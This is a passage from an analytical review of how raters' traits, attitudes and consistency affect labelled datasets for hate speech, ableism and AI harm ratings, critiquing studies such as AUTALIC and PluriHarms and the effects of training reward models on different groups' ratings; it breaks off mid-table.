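Sang and Stanton acknowledge that the patterns "do not directly tell us" how beliefs about hate speech differ, yet they later write that older respondents express different beliefs about violent content. Their analysis does not establish this claim.

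Sap and colleagues found that conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, and swearing as more offensive. Differences in how people use the scale probably don't explain this, because a general habit of choosing high or low numbers would shift both ratings in the same direction.

How much scale use matters also depends on the form of the data. When a rater scores two chatbot answers and the developer keeps only the difference, the intercept drops out:

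(τ + λ × judgment of A) − (τ + λ × judgment of B) = λ × (judgment of A − judgment of B).

A rater who gives everything high marks still prefers the same answer when comparing two. With yes-or-no labels, however, someone with a lower threshold for calling a post "offensive" will flag more posts, even if they would rank the posts in the same order as everyone else. Extra random error affects both comparisons and yes-or-no labels.

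P1SCO shows a similar distinction in a task without a numerical scale. Men applied an average of 1.83 labels per comment and women 1.70, so men would appear more likely to see many of the social functions even if both sexes understood the comments the same way. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore also compared the relative frequency of each label, and still found a difference between men and women. Their test treats each label as independent, but each worker labelled about 50 comments, so the test overstates the strength of the evidence.

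### AUTALIC: nine raters and 2,400 sentences about autism

Sap and colleagues studied how attitudes affect labels. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues have used raters' traits and attitudes to decide how much each label should count. Their dataset, *AUTALIC* (2024), contains 2,400 sentences from Reddit that mention autism or related terms. Raters judged whether each sentence was ableist towards autistic people, meaning that it devalues them or treats them as needing to be fixed.

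Nine undergraduate volunteers, at least three of whom described themselves as neurodivergent, worked in teams of three. Each team labelled 800 sentences as ableist, not ableist or needing more context. The volunteers could see the sentences before and after each one, which often showed whether the writer was autistic, sarcastic or quoting someone else.

Before starting, the raters attended an orientation on the history of discrimination against autistic people. It covered the link between the medical view of autism and the Nazi eugenics programme, and presented neurodiversity, the view that all kinds of brain are valid forms of human diversity. They also received a glossary of terms common in online discussions of autism. One example from the orientation was "At least I am not autistic", where "at least" implies that being autistic is shameful. The labels therefore reflect a standard the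 raters had been taught, not the unguided reactions of the public or of autistic people.

Even with this training, the raters often disagreed. Their average kappa was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority of raters labelled 242 sentences, or 10%, as ableist. Rizvi and colleagues examined 100 of the most disputed sentences and found that 48 used medical terms or stereotypes. Whether a sentence was ableist sometimes depended on who wrote it. A sentence that sorts autistic people by how well they function may be ableist if an outsider writes it, but labelling it ableist could censor an autistic person asking for advice.

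Agreement on this task also depends on procedure. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, by Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, six raters, four of them neurodivergent, labelled sets of similar sentences and discussed their disagreements after each round. The researchers simplified the labels in response to the raters' comments, and agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate. Clearer labels probably helped, but discussion can also make raters converge on the most confident person's view, so higher agreement does not prove that the labels are better.

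### Weighting raters by their scores

The AUTALIC raters also took three psychological tests, which Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Keywords*. The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) measures autistic traits with 50 statements, such as "I often notice small sounds when others do not." The Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale (SATA) measures explicit acceptance, for instance by asking whether autistic people should have children. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people pair words about autism with pleasant and unpleasant words, and researchers use these speeds as an indicator of implicit bias.

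In *Beyond Keywords*, the researchers used the scores to pick out sentences on which raters of a certain kind agreed, such as those with many autistic traits. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, went further and built the scores into the labels. They convert each score to a range from 0 to 1 and reverse the IAT, so that a higher number means less implicit bias. A rater's trust score is the average of the three:

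R = (AQ + SATA + IAT reversed) / 3

A rater's weight W is their trust score divided by the average for their team. The score for a sentence is then the weighted average of its labels, with 1 for ableist and 0 for not ableist:

score = sum of (W × label) / sum of W

A sentence counts as ableist if its score is above 0.5. Raters' trust scores ranged from 0.610 to 0.819 and their weights from 0.881 to 1.168, so the most trusted rater had about a third more weight than the least trusted.

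Weights this close together cannot overturn a two-to-one majority. The weights in a team of three add up to 3, so one rater would need a weight above 1.5 to outvote the other two, and nobody's weight came close. Suppose that a team's weights are 1.15, 0.95 and 0.90. If only the first rater calls a sentence ableist, its score is 1.15/3 = 0.38, and the label is "not ableist". If only the other two do, the score is 0.62, and the label is "ableist". Both labels match the ordinary majority vote.

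The weights can therefore change a final label only when a vote is missing. If the third rater gave no valid answer and only the first of the other two chose "ableist", the score is 1.15/2.10 = 0.55, so the label follows the first rater, who is more trusted. Weighting also changes the scores slightly, which would matter to a developer who trained on them instead of on yes-or-no labels.

### Whether the weighted labels are better

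Rizvi and colleagues call the weighted labels a stricter standard than majority voting. Their main evidence comes from eight language models, which classified the sentences under seven kinds of prompt. Across the 56 combinations, the models' average kappa with the human labels was 0.012 lower when the labels were weighted. The drop is tiny but appeared in 84% of the combinations.

The cause of the drop is unclear, since the formula leaves complete sets of three yes-or-no votes unchanged and the researchers excluded sentences with missing or invalid annotations. Lower agreement with models does not mean that labels are more accurate, because adding random mistakes to the labels would also lower agreement. Elsewhere, Rizvi and colleagues draw support from higher agreement. When prompted to answer as an autistic person, the models agreed slightly more with the three most trusted raters than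 with the three raters who had the most autistic traits, and the researchers write that this "directly validates" the combined score. If the models are poor judges of ableism, as Rizvi and colleagues argue, their agreement cannot validate a group of raters.

Weighting by the IAT alone lowered agreement with the models, while weighting by AQ alone made no significant difference. Weighting by SATA alone raised agreement, because people who expressed more acceptance of autism tended to label fewer sentences as ableist. The choice of tests therefore affects how strict the standard is, although the ranking of the models stayed almost the same under every scheme.

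Nine raters are too few to separate the effect of a trait from the effects of the raters' other characteristics. Only three of the nine scored in the autistic range on the AQ. If those three labelled sentences differently, the cause could be autistic traits, but it could equally be their politics, how carefully they worked or how they interpreted the glossary. Having 7,200 labels doesn't solve this problem, because they all come from the same nine people. With nine raters, a correlation between a trait and the rate of "ableist" labels would have to exceed about 0.67 to reach statistical significance, compared with about 0.08 with 641 raters. Even a correlation as strong as the 0.57 between racist beliefs and racism ratings would usually go undetected with only nine raters.

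One rater gave 99.3% of sentences a label other than "not ableist", while the others did so for 28% to 44%. This rater's agreement with each of the others was close to chance. The rater belonged to the group with high implicit bias, whose members had a kappa of only 0.016 with one another. Rizvi and colleagues argue that such low agreement justifies giving biased raters less weight. But the rater may have misunderstood the instructions or stopped paying attention, and a check for unusual answers would have caught this without any test of attitudes to autism.

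Using acceptance as a measure of reliability also assumes part of the answer. Someone who believes that autistic people should not have children will probably not call a sentence ableist for saying so. Giving this person less weight presupposes that the sentence is ableist. That may well be right, but it means the resulting labels are not independent evidence that accepting raters are more accurate, or that majority voting gives their views too little weight.

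### Insider knowledge

Rizvi and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that some raters understand the sentences better than others. Words such as "aspie" and "autie" can be insults from outsiders but ordinary or affectionate terms among autistic people. People unfamiliar with the subject may also miss the harm in a sentence that describes autism as a defect but contains no hostile words. On this view, giving all raters equal weight treats some raters' lack of knowledge as a difference of opinion.

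A model mislabelled one sentence in the data, "Is that an aspie thing that it bothers me this much", as anti-autistic, even though it identified the writer as probably autistic and "aspie" as a reclaimed term. In the researchers' sample of model explanations, models flagged such terms as ableist in 68% of the cases where raters with many autistic traits did not.

This is a good reason to include raters who know the community, especially when a word's meaning is in question. It is a weaker reason to use this formula, because none of the three tests measures knowledge. Someone can notice small sounds without knowing how autistic people use the word "aspie", and a non-autistic person who has spent years in autistic forums may know this well. Insiders also disagree with one another. Kappa was only 0.21 among the AUTALIC raters with the most autistic traits. Rizvi and colleagues added the two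 measures of bias because they accept that being autistic is not enough to make someone a reliable rater.

Sap and colleagues recommend including raters who speak AAE or understand that its features are not toxic in themselves. Yet Black and white raters in their studies did not differ in how offensive they found AAE posts. Race is only a rough guide to who speaks the dialect, as an AQ score is to who knows the language of autistic forums.

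A developer could test raters' knowledge directly by asking what "aspie" means when an autistic person uses it, or by having them interpret sentences whose writers have explained what they meant. The developer could then give more weight to raters who did well when the question is about meaning. Such a test would not settle whether it is ableist to describe autism as an illness, because people who fully understand such a description still disagree. Giving some raters more weight on that question requires a different justification, such as the claim that autistic people have a special right to decide what demeans them.

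## One hundred raters judging harmful requests to AI: the PluriHarms study

The nine AUTALIC raters were too few to separate the effects of different traits, and the larger studies of psychological traits used dilemmas or social media posts instead of requests to an AI system. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) came closer to the data AI developers use by asking 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI assistant were. The same people also completed questionnaires on their values, moral concerns and empathy.

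### The prompts and the raters

Safety datasets tend to contain mostly clear-cut requests, but Li and colleagues wanted requests that people would disagree about. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. For a prompt about black-market guns, the mildest version asks how to buy a firearm legally, and the most harmful asks for a guide to smuggling and selling guns. A search algorithm then chose 150 of the 62,612 versions. Of those 150, 64% came from the three middle levels of harm and only 2% from the two extremes.

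The raters came from Prolific. For each prompt, they imagined that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer, and rated the harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle defined 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders defined 100. Raters used their own values to place prompts between these two points. A developer could use such ratings to train a filter that blocks harmful requests, but training a reward model requires judgments of answers, which this study did not collect.

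Li and colleagues recruited 108 people and excluded eight who failed attention checks. The remaining 100 rated a few obviously harmful test prompts 92 on average and a few obviously harmless ones 6.6, so most of them evidently understood the scale.

Before rating, participants answered questions about ten life values (such as power, tradition and benevolence), five moral foundations, four aspects of empathy, imagination, and familiarity with AI. Many of the 21 scores overlapped, so the researchers condensed them into three factors:

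- Factor 1 contrasts power and authority with concern for everyone's welfare.
- Factor 2 combines empathy, concern about harm and fairness, imagination and knowledge of AI.
- Factor 3 contrasts tradition and purity with pleasure and excitement.

The researchers describe the factors as only weakly interpretable. They also recorded ten background characteristics, including education, politics, religion, social media use and experience of online toxicity. They did not measure agreeableness, psychopathic traits, autistic traits or alexithymia, so the study can't directly test the findings from earlier sections.

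### Which raters gave higher ratings

The table shows how much of the variance in the 15,000 ratings each set of variables explained. "Traits" here means the three factors and the ten background characteristics.

| Variables in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Traits | 2.3% |
| Traits and their interactions with one another | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits and features of the prompt | 30.7% |

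Raters gave higher ratings if they had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often. Raters who were male, more educated or more liberal gave lower ratings. Li and colleagues report that ten of the 13 traits were significant predictors but name four that were not (race, religion, income and sexual orientation). That adds up to 14, so one of these counts must be wrong.

The direction of the gender effect is also slightly uncertain. Under the researchers' coding, the correlation of 0.22 between gender and politics means that men were more liberal, but they interpret it as showing that women were more liberal. The coding matches their other results, so the interpretation is probably wrong.

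Some traits mattered more in combination. Education strengthened the link between Factor 2 and the ratings, and political differences were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity.

Raters' traits also affected how much weight they gave to particular features of a prompt. Liberal raters gave lower ratings overall, but child harm raised their ratings more than it raised conservatives'. Child harm also had a larger effect on white raters and straight raters. People who leaned towards power and authority on Factor 1 reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to child harm. Religious raters were also more sensitive to sexual content, and older raters were less sensitive to psychological harm.

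These interactions are small. The largest coefficient is 0.036, in standard deviations. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 35 points, then a rater one standard deviation higher on Factor 1 would add about 1.3 points more for each standard deviation of sexual content. All 21 significant interactions between traits and prompt features together account for roughly 1% of the variance.[^2]

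[^2]: This is the sum of the squared coefficients, which treats the interactions as unrelated to one another.

### A hundred raters, not 15,000 ratings

Li and colleagues tested the traits with a mixed-effects model, which gave each prompt its own baseline, called a random intercept:

rating = overall average + prompt baseline + effects of the rater's traits + error

PluriHarms describes no baseline for each rater in this model, in the article or its appendix, although it included one when testing features of the prompts. Some people rate almost everything as more harmful than others do, for reasons that no questionnaire captures. Without a baseline, this tendency goes into the error term, and the model treats the errors in one person's 150 ratings as independent.

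Suppose that ten of the 100 raters have doctorates and that these ten happen to be lenient. Asking each of them about 150 prompts measures their own leniency very precisely but reveals little about other people with doctorates, and asking about 1,500 prompts wouldn't help. To learn about education, the researchers need more people, so the sample size for any trait is the 100 raters.

This is a familiar problem in statistics. Analysts can reach invalid conclusions when they ignore the structure of their data, and Imperial College London's *The Random Side of R* gives repeated measurements from one individual as an example. Their p-values can be far lower than the data support, according to the textbook chapter *Models for non-independence*.

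The size of the problem depends on how much raters differ in their average ratings. A reanalysis by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lets us estimate this. They split the raters into two halves whose averages differed by 13.2 points (t = 5.31). With 50 raters in each half, this implies that raters' averages had a standard deviation of about 14 points. If single ratings had a standard deviation of 35, differences between raters' averages made up about 16% of the total variance (14²/35²).

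For a trait with no real effect, the typical chance error in its standardized coefficient is then roughly

if all ratings were independent: √(1/15,000) ≈ 0.008

with 100 raters who differ this much: √(0.16/100) = 0.04.

The real uncertainty is about five times the amount assumed in the model. A coefficient of 0.016 would look statistically significant, even though chance would produce one at least that large about 69% of the time. Out of 13 irrelevant traits, about nine would therefore appear to be significant predictors, and Li and colleagues found ten. The traits may still matter, but the number of significant results is not evidence that they do.

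The researchers may have included a baseline for each rater without mentioning it, but their results make this unlikely. For ten largely unrelated traits to be significant among only 100 people, they would have to explain about 30% of the variance between raters, or 5% of the total, but the 13 traits explained 2.3%. Li and colleagues have released their data and code, so others can rerun the analysis.

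### A fairer yardstick for traits

A rater's education is the same for all 150 prompts, so it cannot by itself explain why she rates one prompt 10 and another 90. Li and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their low R². A fairer measure is the share of the variance *between raters* that the traits explain. Using the 16% estimate above, that share is 2.3/16, or about 14%.

Thirteen columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about 13% (13/99) of the differences among 100 people. Including interactions between traits raises the share that the raters' traits explain to about 43% (6.9/16), but the researchers had up to 91 variables to choose from (13 traits and 78 pairs of traits), almost as many as they had raters. Searching that many variables can turn up strong patterns in pure noise. Testing the chosen model on new raters would show how much of the 43% is real.

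The interactions between traits and prompt features have the same weakness. Each rater provides only one estimate of how much child harm raises their ratings, so a test of whether liberals are more sensitive to it compares 100 estimates. To account for this, the model would need to let sensitivity vary between raters for reasons other than politics, and Li and colleagues don't describe a term that does this.

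The 27.3% for prompt features is probably also too high, because that model apparently had no baseline for each prompt, although it had one for each rater, and it used 42 features to describe only 150 prompts. The harm levels that the language model assigned in advance are better evidence that content matters, since they had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings.

With 100 raters, a trait needs a correlation of about 0.20 with people's average ratings to reach statistical significance. A study of this size would usually miss a link as weak as the one between psychopathic traits and sacrificial dilemmas (0.12 to 0.16). Even a correlation of 0.20 would not move the average far. In the comparison of Prolific and Ipsos samples described earlier, Prolific participants were about 0.28 standard deviations more liberal. If liberal outlook had a correlation of −0.20 with ratings, that skew would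 lower the average harm rating by

0.28 × 0.20 × 14 ≈ 0.8 points out of 100.

The raters were also all American. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found that raters' cultural region explains variance in safety ratings beyond what age, gender and ethnicity explain. Differences between raters could therefore be larger in an international pool.

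### Predicting a rater from past answers

Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict each person's ratings. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model was given the average ratings of all participants instead, its error was 0.254, only slightly lower than its error of 0.263 with no examples. Random guesses had an error of 0.386.

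A written summary of the person's values, which GPT-4.1 inferred from the same 100 ratings, helped less (0.233) than the ratings themselves. GPT-5 did no better (0.195) than GPT-4.1 when given the ratings.

The drop in error from 0.254 to 0.196 shows that people differ in ways that carry over to new prompts. It doesn't show that personality or background causes the differences, because GPT-4.1 saw only past answers, not the questionnaires. Part of the gain may come from how high or low each person usually rates. If someone's ratings are usually 15 points above average, adding 15 points to every prediction for that person will reduce the error without any knowledge of their values. Comparing GPT-4.1 with a formula that adds each person's usual deviation to each prompt's average rating would show how much more the model had learned.

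Past answers are also less useful than background characteristics for matching a pool to a population, because no census records them.

### Whether the ratings reflect preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether a rating expresses a view the rater actually holds, as all these analyses assume. They draw on research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many seemed to have no settled opinion and to answer only because someone had asked.

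They distinguish four kinds of response. To illustrate them, they searched PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, for people who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | One person's scores for the same answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
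| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a flaw in the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 |

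The researchers examined only cases that were already inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes don't mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. They also sorted the cases partly by content, calling a rating a non-attitude if, for example, they could think of no sensible reason to prefer one reply to "Hello" over another. All 25 concerned greetings, other pleasantries or factual questions, and none of the four cases about contested values was a non-attitude. The table therefore gives little reason to think that people lack views on moral questions, although those views may shift with context.

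In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They thought three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. When they compared each rater's two scores within these pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

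But some people may not see the reactor prompts as equivalent. On average, raters scored the prompt about ignoring alarms at 80 and the one about maximizing power at 65. If they were merely erratic, their errors should mostly cancel out and the averages should be similar. The gap suggests that many raters noticed the same difference in wording, perhaps because maximizing power sounds more like an engineer's goal. It is debatable whether they should have ignored that difference, since wording can be evidence of what a user intends.

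Even a judgment made on the spot can depend on a trait. An anxious rater who has never thought about reactor safety may still react more strongly to the word "alarms" than a calmer one. Such ratings could produce a trait skew, as settled opinions could, and the skew might change with the wording of the prompts.

### A measure of consistency

To measure how consistent each rater was, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They had three language models label the themes independently, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

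inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of the person's ratings chosen at random.

If a rater's scores on privacy prompts have a variance of 600, and random sets of her scores have an average variance of 1,000, her ratio for privacy is 0.6. A ratio near 1 means her scores are about as scattered within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The measure divides by each rater's own variance so that it doesn't penalize people for using the whole scale. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

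Raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (r = −0.65). The more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive.

However, the measure can make a permissive person look inconsistent. Li and colleagues designed the dataset so that prompts on the same theme vary in how harmful they are. A person who distinguishes carefully between asking how identity theft works and asking for help committing it will therefore give scattered ratings to privacy prompts.

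Consider two imaginary raters who never waver. The strict one gives 100 to any request that is at least mildly risky and 0 to the rest. The lenient one gives 100 only to seriously risky requests. Suppose that 90% of the prompts on a theme are at least mildly risky and 50% are seriously risky, compared with 70% and 35% in the whole dataset. The variance of such all-or-nothing ratings is proportional to the share of 100s times the share of 0s, so the ratios are

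strict rater: (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.43

lenient rater: (0.50 × 0.50) / (0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 1.10.

Both raters apply their rules perfectly, but the lenient one appears more erratic than chance. This effect could explain some of the correlation of −0.65. So could careless raters who got past the attention checks, a common problem on online platforms. Random answers would give a ratio near 1 and an average near 50, which is permissive if careful raters average higher.

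### What filtering does to the verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues write in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. Both figures overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the pool, so removing the less consistent half would raise the pool's average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

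The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with draws from the whole pool, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The figure appears to combine the two, since 28 is nearly 19% of the 150 prompts. Dropping the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or about 11%.

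A change on 11% of prompts is still substantial, although borderline prompts like these are the easiest to flip. The 6.6-point shift is about eight times the 0.8 points estimated above for a political skew, so a routine decision about data quality could affect a dataset more than the political makeup of the pool does.

### Whether filtering removes people with particular traits

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether traits predicted the inconsistency ratio, using data from 97 of the raters. They included race, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxicity and the three psychological factors. Their model gave each rater a separate baseline, which avoids the clustering problem in the earlier analysis. No trait significantly predicted the ratio at the 5% level.

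They conclude that no moderate or large predictors exist, so developers can't screen for inconsistency by trait. Evidence from 97 people isn't strong enough to support that conclusion. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, with a standard error of 0.024. The difference is about half the standard deviation between raters, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to a full standard deviation, so the true difference could be zero. If the estimate is right, removing the less consistent half of a pool with equal numbers of men and women would leave it about 40% female.

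The study also can't settle the question for autistic raters, people with alexithymia or people high in psychopathic traits, because it didn't measure these traits. Earlier sections gave some reason to expect differences. If some people judge by explicit rules and others by their feelings, the two groups may differ in how similarly they rate prompts on the same theme.

Filtering disproportionately removes raters who see less harm in the requests. If their leniency is a lasting attitude, removing them skews the pool's traits even when age, gender and politics stay balanced, but if it comes from careless answering, removing them corrects an error.

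Repeating some prompts would help tell these possibilities apart. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5–8% of their items a second time, preferably in a later session. A consistent but lenient rater would give a repeated prompt about the same low score, while a careless rater often would not. Developers could then remove only people whose answers to identical prompts kept changing, and compare their traits with those of the people they kept.

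## What happens when models are trained on one group's ratings

Like most research on raters, the PluriHarms study analysed ratings but did not train models on them. In theory, training can turn a small skew among raters into a large change in a model's behaviour. The few experiments that have tested this compared demographic groups rather than people with different psychological traits, and they found modest changes.

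### How training can magnify a small skew

In the case of the dying father, 49.2% of the population preferred answer A, compared with 51.6% of the skewed pool. A reward model that reproduces these shares exactly gives A a lead over B of

population: ln(0.492/0.508) ≈ −0.032

pool: ln(0.516/0.484) ≈ +0.064.

Both leads are tiny, but their effect depends on how freely the language model can pursue reward. In the reinforcement learning stage, developers maximize

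average reward − β × divergence from the starting model,

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for drifting. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution, although their β is the inverse of this one. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(lead/β). With β = 0.02, it multiplies them by about 0.2 if the ratings come from the population and by about 25 if they come from the pool.

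If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A this often:

| β | Trained on the population's ratings | Trained on the pool's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 96% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters chose it. When the penalty is weak, the model nearly always gives the answer raters narrowly preferred, so a 2.4-point shift among the raters becomes a 79-point shift in the model's behaviour.

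The calculation simplifies real training. It treats A and B as an isolated pair, but a reward model's scores for them also depend on what it learned from thousands of other comparisons. It assumes unlimited data, whereas a real dataset may contain one judgment of this pair or none. It also assumes that developers optimize fully, but they usually stop earlier.

Real reward models don't reproduce raters' shares very accurately either. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a popular reward model in *Beyond the Binary*, using 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predicted share was off by an average of 16 percentage points on prompts with one correct answer and 26 points on prompts with several. The larger error is more than ten times the skew in the example. Some of the error may come from the annotators, who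 were guessing what other people would prefer. Errors this large make the outcome on any single question hard to predict, though a consistent skew could still show up across many questions.

Raters' temporary states could have the same effect as their traits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change what many raters reward, and that optimization could then amplify the change. They present this as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it. If they are right, a researcher who finds that depressed raters judge differently would also need to check whether the job had affected both the raters' mood and their judgments.

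### How a reward model combines people who disagree

A reward model can rank three or more answers differently from the way a majority of raters would. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating another answer when a random rater compares the two. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

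The dying father's case could also include an answer C, in which the model refuses to discuss the subject. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% prefer B to C and C to A, because they would rather the model said nothing than helped arrange a death.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average (Borda count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helps | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: advises declining | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
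| C: refuses to discuss | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to both alternatives. If the first group supplied 70% of the judgments instead, A would come first, with 70% to B's 65%. A skewed pool can therefore change the top answer without changing which answer the majority prefers. The ranking here flips when the first group's share reaches two-thirds, so a developer who looked only for questions with splits near 50% would miss the flip.

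Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose that the information costs each high-income student 1 point of benefit and gives each low-income student 20. If 80% of users have high incomes, the average benefit of including it is

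0.20 × 20 − 0.80 × 1 = 3.2 points.

But only 20% of raters prefer the answer that includes it, so the reward model scores that answer about 1.4 lower than the other (ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ −1.4). The gap would be the same whether the low-income students gained 1,000 points each or just 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

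A perfectly representative pool would lose the minority's strong preference too. The same could happen when autistic raters find an answer about autism demeaning and most other raters slightly prefer it. Matching the pool to the population would give autistic people the right number of votes but would not record how strongly they objected. Ignoring intensity does have an advantage because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

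They also propose a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When one version of the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, the answers' text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two combined. Developers can use such a model to detect hidden disagreement even if nobody recorded who the raters were, but they can't use it to identify the trait responsible.

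### An experiment with American and German raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether group differences survive training. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to adopt a persona, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

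The abstract reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds, not in ratings. The last column of the table converts the odds ratios into more familiar terms.

| Judgment | Groups | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agreed, the first group's share would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men and women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotyped | Men and women | 0.79 | 44% |
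| Emotionally aware | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black and White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitive | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive | Black and White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpful | Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

These results are fairly solid because the statistical model gave each rater a separate baseline. The trait analysis in PluriHarms apparently did not. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five judgments. Raters within the same group also disagreed a lot, with agreement about toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44 (1 would be perfect).

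Ali and colleagues then took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimization to train seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, once on each group's ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over the seven models,

- training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's;
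- training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives';
- training on White participants' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'.

The directions of these effects make sense given how each group rated answers. Women were quicker to call an answer toxic, so training on their ratings reduced toxicity more. Conservatives and Black participants were quicker to rate an answer as emotionally aware, so training on their ratings did less to improve emotional awareness. The effects were also specific to the quality being rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly change emotional awareness.

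Unlike in the calculation for the dying father, training did not magnify the differences here. Gaps of roughly 5 to 9 points between groups of raters led to gaps of 3.5 to 4.9 points on GPT-4o-mini's scale, a modest overall effect. However, the two scales aren't equivalent, and an average over many prompts could hide large changes on a few close ones.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

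In each comparison, all seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, so their results are not independent, and anything odd about either set would affect all seven. The 138 Black participants supplied about 690 ratings of emotional awareness across a set of 1,761 answers, so the Black and White participants probably rated largely different answers. The difference matters because different data can change a model by different amounts even when the number of training steps is the same, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) explains when comparing models trained on different selections of raters.

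As a control, the researchers could split the White participants' ratings in half at random and train the models on each half. If the resulting models often differed by about 0.046, the gap between the Black and White results could easily be due to chance. Ali and colleagues don't list such a comparison among their training runs.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, so its standards also affect the results. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might give answers that Black users find emotionally aware but GPT-4o-mini scores low. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but that only shows that its scores are similar to those two people's. Having new Black and White raters judge both models' answers would be more informative. Each group might prefer the model trained on its own group's ratings, in which case neither model would simply be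 more emotionally aware than the other.

### Groups, rating scales and majority votes

In separate experiments, Ali and colleagues varied the rating scale and the way they combined ratings. They measured how much training reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
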